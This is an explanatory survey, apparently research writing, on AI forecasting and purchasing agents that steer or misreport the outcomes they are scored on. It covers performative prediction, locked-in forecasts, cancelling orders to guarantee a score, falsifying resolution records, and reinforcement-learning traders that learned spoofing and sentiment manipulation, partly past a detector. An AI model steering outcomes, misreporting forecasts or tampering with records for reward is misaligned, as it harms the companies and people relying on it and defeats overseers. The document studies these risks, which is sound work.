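# Detecting AI Agents That Steer the Outcomes They Are Rewarded for Predicting

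## What does it mean for a forecaster to steer an outcome?

Forecasting means putting probabilities on events that have not happened yet, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates in March or whether a shipment will arrive on time. In the last few years, AI systems built on large language models have started making forecasts, and their developers grade them by comparing the stated probabilities with what happened. A forecaster graded this way can raise its score by knowing more about the event. If it has some influence over the event, it can also steer, which means acting or choosing its forecast so that the event changes in a way that improves its score.

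### Scores and resolutions

A scored forecaster is a person or AI system that states probabilities and earns a reward according to how well those probabilities match what happens. For AI systems, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) requires a language model to contribute to a prediction that someone can check against the outcome under an explicit scoring rule, which excludes commentary without a number. Each question has a resolution criterion, which defines what counts as a yes, and a resolution date. The score depends on the resolution, which is the official decision on what happened.

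Resolving a forecasting question often only requires looking up the answer. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a training system that generates questions from 72 websites, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on April 18. Once the answer is due, a program retrieves it from the source. If the source has published nothing usable, the system leaves the question out of the scoring.

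Suppose a manufacturer has handed some of its purchasing to an AI agent. On Monday morning, the agent has to state the probability that a supplier will deliver a batch of valves by five o'clock on Friday, and it says 70%. The answer counts as yes if the warehouse's receiving log shows the valves, and as no otherwise, even if the order has been cancelled.

The usual measure for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If the valves arrive, the agent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and if they do not, it scores 0.7² = 0.49. An unskilled forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes.

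Suppose the true chance of delivery is 70%. An agent that reports 70% gets an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it exaggerates to 90% or hedges at 50%, the average worsens to 0.25. No report gets a better average score than the true probability, and scoring rules with this property are called proper. Let S(p, q) be the average score of a forecaster who reports p when the true probability is q, with the sign flipped so that higher is better. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if every report other than q does worse.

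That definition holds the true probability q fixed while the report p varies. It assumes that predictions cannot influence outcomes, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. That assumption is safe for the temperature in Dallas, but the purchasing agent has an email account and authority over the order, so it can affect whether the valves arrive on Friday. It can send the supplier daily reminders or offer to pay for faster freight. It can also cancel the order, which ensures that the valves don't arrive.

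### Three routes to a better score

**Publishing the forecast.** Researchers call a prediction performative when publishing or using it changes the thing predicted, which can happen even if the forecaster does nothing else. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that names the fastest way home from a concert. So many drivers follow the advice that the road jams and the route is no longer the fastest, though nobody was trying to manipulate anything. In the valve case, the supplier might learn that its customer expects a late delivery and decide to serve a more demanding customer first.

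Oesterheld and colleagues give a higher-stakes example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their savings after seeing the forecast. With the response curve they invented for the example, a published forecast of 30% leads to a run about 25% of the time, and a forecast of 75% leads to one about 77% of the time. Only three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, match the probability of a run that results from publishing them. These are called self-consistent forecasts, or fixed points. The choice between 10% and 90% may decide whether the bank survives. A forecaster that chooses among the three to improve its score is steering, even though each would be accurate once published. It has an incentive to do so because near-certain events are easier to score well on. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson describes the same conflict of interest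 in an adviser whose forecasts inform a decision, since the adviser gains by pushing the decision-maker towards more predictable actions.

**Acting on the event.** Once the purchasing agent has submitted its number, called a locked-in forecast, it effectively has a bet on the result. If it said 70%, it does better if the valves come, and it can make that more likely by chasing the supplier. After a forecast of 20%, it would do better if they did not come, and it could make sure of that by cancelling the order. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) raised this worry about prediction markets, where people bet on events. It pointed out that an in-house market on whether a product will launch successfully may give an employee a reason to sabotage the launch.

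How much this matters depends on what the forecaster can influence. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asked bots in its spring 2026 AI tournament how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. A bot that reads the news and returns a number has very little influence over either outcome, but an agent that schedules Tesla's shipments could change how many vehicles are delivered in the quarter.

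**Tampering with the record.** The agent could also leave the valves alone and falsify the receiving log. If it has permission to edit the log, it can enter the valves as received; if it does not, it can email a warehouse clerk and say that they came in through another door. This changes only the resolution, not the event, but the agent's score depends on the resolution. People have tried similar things to win bets. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of July 2026, mentions prediction market bettors who threatened journalists to make them cover up information that would have made the bettors lose, though it calls such cases rare. Tampering also makes oversight harder, because the overseer can no longer rely on the log that would normally expose a bad forecast.

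### Influence that is not steering

A forecast can change an outcome without anyone steering it. Suppose the agent says on Monday that the valves have a 20% chance of arriving on time. The production manager reads the forecast and phones the supplier's director, and the valves arrive on Thursday, in time. The baseline outcome, meaning what would have happened without the influence in question, was probably a missed delivery. By changing that outcome, the forecast worsened the agent's score to 0.64, from the 0.04 it would have received for a missed delivery. Some American school districts use forecasts this way on purpose. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe how these districts predict each pupil's chance of graduating and spend extra effort on the pupils with low predictions. When the help works, the prediction turns out wrong. An overseer who asked only whether the forecast had altered the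 outcome would wrongly flag both the manager's phone call and the school programme as steering, even though a warning that averts what it predicts makes the forecaster's score worse.

The other innocent case is harder to judge, and it will be the more common one in business. Suppose the company told the agent to get the valves in by Friday and also to report how likely that was. The agent says 70%, chases the supplier, and the valves arrive. Its action changed the outcome and improved its score, which is also what an overseer would see if the agent had steered. But chasing the supplier was part of the job it was given. It was steering if the agent did this to make its 70% forecast score well, and not if it did so because the company needed the valves. The emails may read the same either way.

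Cancelling an order is stronger evidence of steering. If an agent forecasts that an order will be late and then cancels it while the company still wants it, the agent improves its score in a way that harms the company. Even then, there may be an ordinary explanation, such as the supplier going bankrupt on Wednesday or the customer who needed the valves withdrawing. An overseer therefore needs to know what the agent did and what effect it had, and also needs a way to find out why the agent did it.

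Market regulators have faced this problem for about a century. A trader may hold a contract that pays out according to Friday's closing price of wheat and also own enough wheat to move that price. The purchasing agent is in a similar position after it submits its forecast, because it has a stake in a result it can change. Lawmakers could not simply forbid people to move prices, since ordinary trading, such as buying a large amount of wheat, also moves them. Regulators and courts have had to distinguish traders who move a price in the course of business from those who trade in order to move it. In US commodities law, the test is roughly whether the trader intended to create a price that supply and demand would not have produced. Past cases offer practical guidance on proving this intent from orders, timing and messages, and an overseer of AI agents has much the same evidence to work with.

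### AI forecasting in late 2026

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that guides its research. Astral Codex Ten tried one built by the company FutureSearch, asking whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system sent subsidiary agents to read websites, and after five minutes it estimated a 7% chance and listed 212 sources. The run cost $8. A human superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, put the chance at 5 to 10%.

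The newest comparison of bots with the best human forecasters is Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot in the summer season, down from nine in spring.

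Results from a benchmark called ForecastBench support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison for this reason. Good Judgment sells the work of human superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Its other main piece of evidence, the large lead that Metaculus's professionals used to hold over the bots, is now weaker because that lead nearly disappeared in the 2026 seasons. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems and the best people now forecast about equally well.

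Part of the recent progress comes from using reinforcement learning to train models directly on real outcomes. The model makes many forecasts, a scoring rule grades each one, and training adjusts the model so that whatever led to good scores becomes more likely. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used this method to improve the Brier score of a mid-sized open model by 27%. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model to do its own searching, using 1,028 events from Polymarket, a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. On new questions, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Many of these questions had several possible answers, and the score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for all of them, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.25 that a 50% forecast scores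 on a yes-or-no question. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.771.

All of AlphaBet's training events were already over, so the model could not change their results. It searched an archive cut off at the date of each forecast. Han and colleagues train on questions that are still open. Each evening their system issues questions due to resolve the next day, and the model searches the web and commits to its probabilities. About 24 hours later, the outcomes determine its rewards. A model that can only search and read has almost no way to change those outcomes, but a purchasing agent in the same daily cycle would have many ways to do so if it had an email account and control of the order book. Xu and colleagues list the feedback between deployed forecasts and the events they concern among the field's open problems.

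## Why can a score that rewards honesty also reward steering?

A proper scoring rule is sure to reward honesty only if the forecaster cannot influence the event. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this condition in a 1956 paper on paying for forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes his wording, which also rules out influence by the person paying, and notes that most later work assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that he had imagined paying a weatherman based on the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, which a weatherman cannot change.

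Some algebra shows what changes when the forecaster has influence. If the agent reports p and the true probability is q, its average Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is a penalty for inaccuracy, and it disappears when the report equals the true probability. The first term measures how uncertain the event is. The weatherman can't change this term, so he can only improve his average score by being accurate, but the purchasing agent can also improve its average by changing q.

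### Influence before the forecast

An honest forecaster incurs no inaccuracy penalty, so its average score is q(1 − q), where q is the event's chance and a lower score is better. The score is 0.25 when the event has an even chance and 0.09 when the chance is either 90% or 10%. Suppose the valves have an even chance of arriving by Friday. Before giving a forecast, the agent could book express freight, raise the chance to 90% and report 90%. It could also start a dispute with the supplier over an old invoice, lower the chance to 10% and report 10%. Both actions improve its average score by 0.16, because the score doesn't depend on whether the company needs the valves.

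The agent can score even higher by cancelling the order. The chance of delivery falls to zero, the agent reports 0%, and it gets a perfect score. Guaranteeing a failure is usually easier than guaranteeing a success, so an agent that cared only about its score would often gain more by sabotaging an outcome than by helping it along. Its forecasting record would also look excellent, because no event it called impossible would happen.

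A different proper scoring rule would not remove the problem, because the incentive comes from rewarding the agent for gathering information, which people want a scoring rule to do. Suppose the agent phones the supplier's depot instead. Half the time it hears that the valves are on the lorry and raises its estimate to 90%, and half the time it hears that they are not and lowers its estimate to 10%. Its average score improves from 0.25 to 0.09. The company wants the agent to make that call, and McCarthy's paper was partly about motivating the weatherman to carry out useful experiments. But the agent's score would improve by exactly as much if it acted to make the outcome equally predictable.

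Under every strictly proper rule, with scores written so that higher is better, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of q. Its graph curves upwards like a bowl, so its highest point is always at one of the ends. Oesterheld and colleagues use this to show that a forecaster choosing among several self-consistent forecasts does best with an extreme one.

The two ends need not offer the same expected reward. Suppose the company adds a bonus of one point whenever the valves arrive. The bonus does not depend on the report, so the rule remains proper, but the honest forecaster's expected reward becomes q², which increases as q goes from 0 to 1. The agent still has an incentive to influence the event, but now toward the valves arriving, as the company intended.

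### A submitted forecast works like a bet

Once the agent has submitted its forecast, p cannot change. The agent scores (1 − p)² if the valves arrive and p² if they do not, and lower scores are better, so delivery improves its score by 2p − 1. After a forecast of 70%, the improvement is 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40 points. If the agent can raise the true probability of delivery from 70% to 80%, its average score improves from 0.21 to 0.17. After a forecast of 20%, 2p − 1 is −0.6, so the agent's score is 0.6 points better if the valves do not arrive.

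Changing a forecast under the Brier score is exactly equivalent to placing a bet. Suppose a contract pays one point if the valves arrive. Reporting 70% instead of 50% has the same consequences as buying 0.4 of these contracts at an average price of 0.6, for a total of 0.24 points. If the valves arrive, the agent collects 0.4 and is 0.16 ahead, which matches the improvement in its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09. If they don't, it loses 0.24, which matches the change from 0.25 to 0.49. The average price is 0.6 because the price in effect rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 as the agent buys. A forecaster that can't influence the outcome keeps buying until the price reaches the probability it believes, so the rule encourages honest reports. McCarthy similarly described the ideal payment to a weatherman as selling him the business and making a fair side bet with him on the weather.

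The agent's stake in the outcome grows with its confidence. The stake is zero at a forecast of 50% and 0.98 at 99%. Another common measure, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this score, a forecast of p gives a stake of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 at 70% and 4.6 at 99%, and grows without limit as the forecast approaches 100%.

However, a confident forecaster usually has less left to change. If the agent honestly forecast a 95% chance of delivery, making delivery certain raises the probability by only five points and improves the agent's average Brier score by 0.045. After an honest forecast of 70%, the improvement is 0.12. Under the Brier score, the incentive to act is strongest after moderately confident forecasts. The gain from causing the event peaks at 0.125 after a forecast of 75%, and by symmetry the gain from preventing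 it peaks after a forecast of 25%.

### When the forecast alone moves the event

Now suppose the agent only publishes its forecast, and the supplier reads it. The supplier gives priority to customers who expect their goods on time, so a higher forecast makes delivery more likely. Let the true probability be 0.5 + 0.4p, where p is the published forecast. Solving p = 0.5 + 0.4p gives about 83.3%, the only forecast that equals the probability it produces, but the agent can get a better score by reporting a different number.

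| Published forecast | True probability of delivery | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| 70% | 78% | 0.178 |
| 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.139 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.122 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.100 |

The agent scores best by reporting 100%, although it knows that the valves will then arrive only 90% of the time. The ten-point exaggeration adds 0.01 for inaccuracy but lowers the uncertainty term from 0.139 to 0.09. The company gets a false forecast and also a different chance of delivery than an honest forecast would have produced.

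Even a small exaggeration improves the agent's score. If the agent raises its report from 83.3% to 84.3%, the true probability rises by 0.4 points, so the report is now 0.6 points too high. The inaccuracy penalty is 0.006², or 0.000036, while the uncertainty term falls by about 0.0027, roughly seventy times as much. The penalty is proportional to the square of the exaggeration, but the benefit is proportional to the exaggeration itself, so the benefit is larger when the exaggeration is small enough. In the bet, the agent keeps buying contracts above their true value because each purchase raises the value of those it already holds.

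*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) works out this case for yes-or-no events. In its "drift" model, the true probability moves part of the way from its baseline towards the forecast. Under every strictly proper scoring rule, the forecaster gains by departing from the baseline unless the baseline is 0%, 50% or 100%. With the Brier score, the forecaster overstates baselines above 50% and understates those below. If the baseline is 70% and the probability moves a fifth of the way towards the forecast, the best report by Chan's formula is 76.7%, and the event then happens 71.3% of the time. Chan also adds audits that penalize misreporting. A larger expected penalty brings the best report closer to the baseline, but no finite penalty makes them equal.

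Whether a forecaster gains by overstating or understating a probability depends on how people react to the forecast. Chan also considers elections in which a candidate's supporters stay at home if a forecast calls victory nearly certain. An extreme forecast then pulls the true probability back towards 50%, which makes the result harder to predict, so the forecaster scores better by understating a likely win.

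Sometimes the way people react to a forecast leaves the forecaster no honest answer. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% is then followed by few infections, and a forecast of 50% or less is followed by many, so no forecast can be correct. The forecaster gets the best available Brier score, 0.25, by reporting exactly 50%, and the epidemic follows. Reporting 51% would have prevented the epidemic but earned a slightly worse score of 0.26.

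### How general the problem is

The supplier's reaction in the table and Chan's two models are invented examples. Oesterheld and colleagues study the case where the true probability is an arbitrary function f(p) of the report, known to the forecaster but not to the person asking for the forecast. They first show that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, they construct a function under which that forecast is the only self-consistent one, but another report scores better.

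The construction starts from a world in which every forecast comes true exactly. All forecasts are then self-consistent, and the forecaster prefers an extreme one because it makes the event more predictable. The construction then weakens the forecast's influence very slightly, so that only one self-consistent forecast remains. The score changes only gradually as the influence weakens, so the extreme forecast keeps its advantage. For example, suppose a forecast of p gives the event a probability of f(p) = 0.95p + 0.03. The only self-consistent forecast is 60%, and an honest forecaster who reports it averages 0.24 on the Brier score, where lower is better. If the forecaster reports 100% instead, the event happens 98% of the time and the average is 0.02.

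The second theorem shows that if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is the best report. The reason is the comparison above between what a small lie gains and what it loses. The gain vanishes only if the forecast has no influence at the self-consistent point, or if the honest score is at its worst there, which for the Brier score means 50%. A randomly drawn smooth function almost never meets either condition.

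In the example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, an honest forecaster who chose the self-consistent forecast of 10% or 90% would have an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. The best score comes from reporting 100%, since the response curve then gives a 94.6% chance of a run and an average score of 0.054. An AI that optimized its Brier score would therefore announce that the bank is certain to fail, which would make failure more likely than any honest forecast would.

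### How large the distortion can be

The second theorem counts a misreport of a thousandth of a percentage point as a departure from honesty, so it gives no idea of the size of the problem. For that, Oesterheld and colleagues derive upper limits. They depend mainly on the slope of the reaction, meaning how far the true probability moves for each point added to the forecast. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, a best report strictly between 0% and 100% satisfies

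p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is the slope at p. The gap between the report and the true probability is therefore at most half the steepest slope. If ten points added to the forecast move the true probability by one point, the slope is 0.1 and the report can be off by at most five percentage points. A news-reading bot whose forecasts barely affect anything has a slope close to zero, and so has almost no reason to misreport.

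With more influence, the distortion can be severe. At a slope of 0.5 the limit is 25 percentage points, and simulations confirm that forecasters can reach the limits at slopes up to 0.5. Suppose the self-consistent forecast is 51%. The best report is then 100%, after which the event happens 75.5% of the time. The forecaster's average score improves only from 0.250 to 0.245. A forecaster that optimizes perfectly can therefore make a very inaccurate report, and greatly change the outcome's probability, for a tiny gain in score. One that optimizes less precisely might never detect that gain.

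The size of the distortion depends on the scoring rule. The limit in percentage points is about 22 times the slope for the logarithmic score and 50 times for the Brier score. In the supplier example, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 94%, and delivery then happens about 88% of the time. The logarithmic score also deters false certainty, because a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Under the Brier score, the best report is often exactly 0% or 100% even though the event remains uncertain.

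For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a designer who knows an upper limit on the slope can choose a proper rule that keeps the gap as small as desired. Their rules use exponential functions, so the penalty for misreporting grows fast enough from one probability to the next to outweigh the benefit of moving the event. The drawback is that the penalties become very uneven. To keep the gap within one percentage point at a slope of 0.5, an exponential rule has to penalize a small error near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well in one range and badly in another. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has the same defect.

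These rules also do not prevent one form of steering. When a reaction has several self-consistent forecasts, the forecaster still prefers the highest or the lowest of them. It would report almost honestly, but its choice of forecast would also select which outcome occurs.

A steep scoring rule can't deter every dishonest report when there are three or more possible outcomes. A report on a yes-or-no event can only move up or down, and a steep enough rule penalizes every such move heavily. But if the valves might arrive on Thursday, on Friday or later, the forecaster can shift probability among the three outcomes in many directions, and some of these shifts leave an honest forecaster's score almost unchanged. People's reaction to such a shift may make the outcome more predictable, and the forecaster then scores better by lying. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can prevent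 this, and that when the forecaster's influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the slope. The error their proof guarantees is only about 0.013 times the slope, so the theorem rules out a perfect rule but doesn't show that every rule is badly wrong.

To gauge typical errors, they simulated events with five possible outcomes under the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions and found the best report for each, except in 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. The average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the runs had distances above 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when influence was stronger (a correlation of 0.31), but they correlated somewhat more strongly with how far the self-consistent forecast was from giving all five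 outcomes equal probability (0.41). Because the reactions were random matrices, these results show that large errors are common in the model, but they don't estimate how strongly real people respond to forecasts.

### When forecasters take the outcome as given

All these results describe a forecaster that looks for the report with the best expected score, taking into account how each report would change the event. Oesterheld and colleagues also study forecasters that ignore this effect. Such a forecaster looks for the report that would score best if the true probability stayed where its current forecast has put it. It has a reason to change its forecast whenever the forecast differs from that probability, so it can settle only on a self-consistent forecast.

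A forecaster can reach a self-consistent forecast by repeatedly changing the forecast to match what followed the last one. Given how the supplier reacts, a forecast of 50% leads to deliveries 70% of the time, so the next forecast is 70%. That leads to 78%, then 81% and 82%, approaching 83.3%. Similar results hold in two other settings. If a learner compares itself with alternative forecasts using the outcomes that actually occurred, ignoring what those alternatives would have caused, it does well in the long run only if its prediction errors shrink towards zero. And in a prediction market where each trader has little influence, the market's forecast ends up close to a self-consistent one.

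The forecast still influences the event in these settings. In the bank example, repeated correction moves a starting forecast of 55% down to 10%, and the bank probably survives, but it moves a starting forecast of 65% up to 90%, and the bank probably fails. The bank's fate therefore depends on an arbitrary starting point, although this is not steering, because the forecaster has not chosen between the outcomes to improve its score. The method also requires the forecast's influence to be weak enough for the corrections to settle. It deals only with influence that runs through the forecast, so it does not protect against an agent that submits its forecast and then cancels the order.

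Some training methods treat the outcome as fixed, and others do not. Suppose a model forecasts 83.3% in the supplier example. One method waits for the outcome, then adjusts the forecast up if the valves arrived and down if they did not. At 83.3%, these corrections cancel out on average. A second method, called a policy gradient, tries out different forecasts and makes the ones that scored well more likely. A forecast of 90% averages 0.122 and one of 80% averages 0.148, where lower is better, so this method would push the model upwards, away from the honest answer. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the second method favours the report that scores best once its influence on the event is included. They add that a developer can bring this incentive back by accident, for instance by training many models with the first method and keeping the one with the best total score.

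## Do trained systems learn to steer?

A forecaster can have an incentive to steer without learning to do it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen steering only if the model tries to influence an event during training, the attempt changes the outcome, and the score improves as a result. An agent that trains on last year's valve orders can't affect whether the valves arrived, so no email it writes will improve its score. Training on questions that have already resolved therefore doesn't reward influence, even when the same model would have a strong incentive to steer in live use. Training on open questions can reward it, and so can training in a simulator that responds to the agent's actions.

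### Learning with and without influence

Mizuta (2020) isolated this difference in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* by running the same learning program in a simulated stock market where its trades affected prices and against prices that its trades did not affect.

The market had 900 artificial traders, which based their orders on the stock's fundamental value, its recent price changes and chance. The learning program controlled one more trader, which could buy a share, sell a share or do nothing at each of 800 moments. Mizuta gave the program no trading strategy. It started with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions, tried each list in its own copy of the market, and kept the 400 most profitable. It replaced most of the others with mixtures of those 400, made random changes, and repeated the process for 1,500 rounds. Every copy of the market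 used the same random numbers, so any difference in profit came from the program's trades.

The best list bought heavily at the start, which raised the price. Other traders treated the rise as a trend and bought too, so the price kept climbing after the program had almost stopped buying. The program then sold its shares at the higher price. The second run used backtesting, the usual way to evaluate a trading program, in which the program trades against recorded prices that its own orders cannot move. The best list in that run mostly bought shares because they were trading below their fundamental value.

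Mizuta ran the whole search only once. The simulated traders were easy to exploit because most of them gave far more weight to recent price changes than to fundamental value. The program learned a list of trades for one market, which would be useless in any other. The result shows that a learner can find manipulation without anyone intending it to, but not how easily or how often this would happen.

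### How developers train forecasters now

Most published training of AI forecasters resembles backtesting. Han and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that the systems trained on real outcomes used only questions that had already resolved. UniPat AI had trained a system on live questions, but it based the reward on a rubric for the research process, so changing an event would not have increased the reward.

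In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 7,076 questions about news events from July 2024 to January 2026. For each question, the model read material from before a cutoff date and made eight forecasts, which a program scored against the known outcome. Ye and colleagues also trained their model, AlphaBet, on past events, but it could run short programs for calculations, and it forecast each event as of several dates before it resolved.

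Turtel and colleagues also provide evidence on how closely trained models follow their theoretical incentives. They trained five copies of the model with five different proper scoring rules, all of which reward honesty in theory. The copy trained on the Brier score reached the best Brier score, 0.1648, compared with 0.1861 before training. The copy trained on the logarithmic score was better calibrated, with probabilities that differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 4.3 percentage points. The average difference was 9.5 points for a copy trained with a rule that concentrates on probabilities near 50%. Each rule had only one training run, so some of these differences may be luck, but 200 training steps did not bring all five copies to the same honest forecasts. Theorems about steering likewise identify the report that would score best, but a trained model may stop well short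 of it.

The FutureWorld system of Han and colleagues is the exception, because it trains on questions that have not yet resolved. Each day it collects about 2,000 candidate questions and keeps around 500 for the model to research. Three open models improved over successive rounds of this training. However, they could only search the web and state probabilities, so they had almost no way to influence the outcomes they were trained to predict.

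If a developer added an email account and control of some orders, the method of grading would matter a great deal. Turtel et al. and Ye et al. both have the model attempt each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. In a live system, all of these attempts would share one real outcome. Suppose the purchasing agent makes eight attempts at Monday's question about the valves. It reports 70% in all eight but emails the supplier in only one. If the email works, the valves arrive for every attempt, and all eight score 0.09. The attempt with the email scores no better than average, so training does not reinforce emailing.

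An attempt still gets some credit for its influence if the agent also changes its report. One that sends the email and then reports 90% scores 0.01 and does better than the others. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average preserves the incentives of the scoring rule, but they assume that the reports do not affect the shared outcome. The dilution also disappears if each attempt concerns a different order or runs in its own copy of a simulator, as Mizuta's lists did, because the attempt that sent the email then gets the whole benefit. A company that trained purchasing agents in a simulated warehouse would therefore reward influence more directly than one that trained them on a stream of shared live questions.

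### Steering that training never rewarded

A model trained only on past events may still steer once someone gives it influence. Hudson lists several ways this could happen, including search at run time. Suppose a developer trains a model on resolved questions, then puts it inside a program that drafts twenty plans, uses the model to predict the Brier score each would earn, and carries out the one with the best predicted score. If one plan is to cancel the valve order and forecast 0%, a model that has learned how purchasing works will correctly predict a perfect score for it. The program will choose that plan even though training never rewarded a cancellation. A more accurate model would make this worse because it would be better at predicting which interventions work.

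The danger comes from selecting a plan by its expected score. Many programs draw several answers from a model for other reasons. For example, Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts in one check, which gives no advantage to an answer that would change the event. Hudson adds that a model might learn during training to run its own search, in which case the developer would not see a separate program doing it.

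Steering could also arise from how a model generalises from its training. One model might learn to report what the evidence supports, while another might learn to make its forecasts match the results by any means available. On questions that have already resolved, the second model can only do this by forecasting well, so the two behave identically and earn the same scores. They behave differently only when the model can affect an event and knows it can. Developers therefore can't determine which of the two models they have trained by scoring it on past questions, however many they use.

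Choosing the best-scoring of many models can also reward influence, as Oesterheld and colleagues warned. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines learning systems that change the data they will later receive. For example, a recommendation system could predict clicks more easily if its users' tastes became more predictable. In small test environments, Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer loop of selection could reveal an incentive of this kind that the inner training had left hidden. Q-learning, a common trial-and-error learning method, sometimes exploited the incentive too.

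Customers could have a similar effect. If companies buy whichever purchasing agent has the best forecasting record, they may favour one that cancels doubtful orders.

### Trading agents that learned to manipulate

Researchers have studied learned manipulation mainly with small trading programs in simulated markets. These programs are usually rewarded for profit, but some have much the same stake in an outcome as a forecaster that has already submitted its number. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, gave a simulated trader such a stake. A benchmark is a published figure, such as an interest rate, that other contracts use to set payments. The simulated benchmark depended on market trades, and the trader held outside contracts whose value depended on the benchmark.

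Some versions of the trader learned their strategy through deep reinforcement learning. Manipulation reduced the trader's gains in the market but significantly increased its gains from outside contracts. With those contracts included, the traders as a group gained overall, at the expense of whoever held the other side of the contracts. A purchasing agent could make a similar trade-off by spending the company's money on express freight to improve its score on a forecast of 70%. The loss would appear in the freight budget rather than in the agent's score.

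**Learning to spoof.** Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts them, often to give a false impression of demand. A spoofer might buy shares, place many buy orders just below the current price, wait for other traders to respond by bidding the price up, then sell the shares and cancel the orders. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a program that only maximized profit would learn to do this. (Whether such a program can have the intention that the definition requires is a separate legal question.) The simulated market included ten high-frequency traders that were easy to mislead because they used unfilled orders to predict prices.

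Byrd's program trained with Q-learning over ten simulated trading days and then traded for ten more. To measure spoofing, Byrd trained a detector on examples from a hand-written spoofing program. The detector examined twenty consecutive actions and scored them from 0 to 1, where 1 meant spoofing. The table shows average daily results. Those for the unrestricted learner are at the largest order size Byrd tested.

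| Trading program | Its profit | High-frequency traders' profit | Detector reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest strategy | $517 | −$1,654 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written spoofing strategy | $48,627 | −$158,853 | 0.842 |
| Restricted learner | $405 | −$1,776 | 0.000 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | −$756,587 | 0.755 |
| Learner with reduced reward for suspicious profits | $19,987 | −$86,130 | 0.072 |
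| Learner with suspicious actions made less likely | $21,871 | −$83,964 | 0.043 |

The restricted and unrestricted learners had the same goal and the same amount of training. The restricted one could only buy at the available price, sell what it owned or wait. The unrestricted one could also place buy orders below the market price and cancel them, and it earned about 150 times as much. The same reward produced honest trading or apparent spoofing, depending on which actions the learner could take. A company makes a similar choice when it decides whether its forecasting agent may cancel orders.

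For the last two rows, Byrd used the detector during training to discourage spoofing, and concluded that these learners stayed profitable without spoofing. The other columns make this less certain. Both learners still earned about forty times as much as the honest strategy, and the high-frequency traders still lost about fifty times as much as they did against that strategy. The learners may have found a legitimate way to profit, or a kind of manipulation that the detector missed. The detector was trained on a single hand-written spoofer, and Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance works only on behaviour the detector can recognize.

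**Learning to post.** An agent with access to a language model can also influence people by writing to them. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, connected a trading program to a small language model that wrote social media posts about a stock. About every thirty seconds, the program chose how many shares to trade and a number from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive) that set the mood of the next post. A second trading program bought and sold according to the mood of the posts it read. Byrd rewarded the first program for increasing the value of its portfolio but gave it no information about what its two numbers did.

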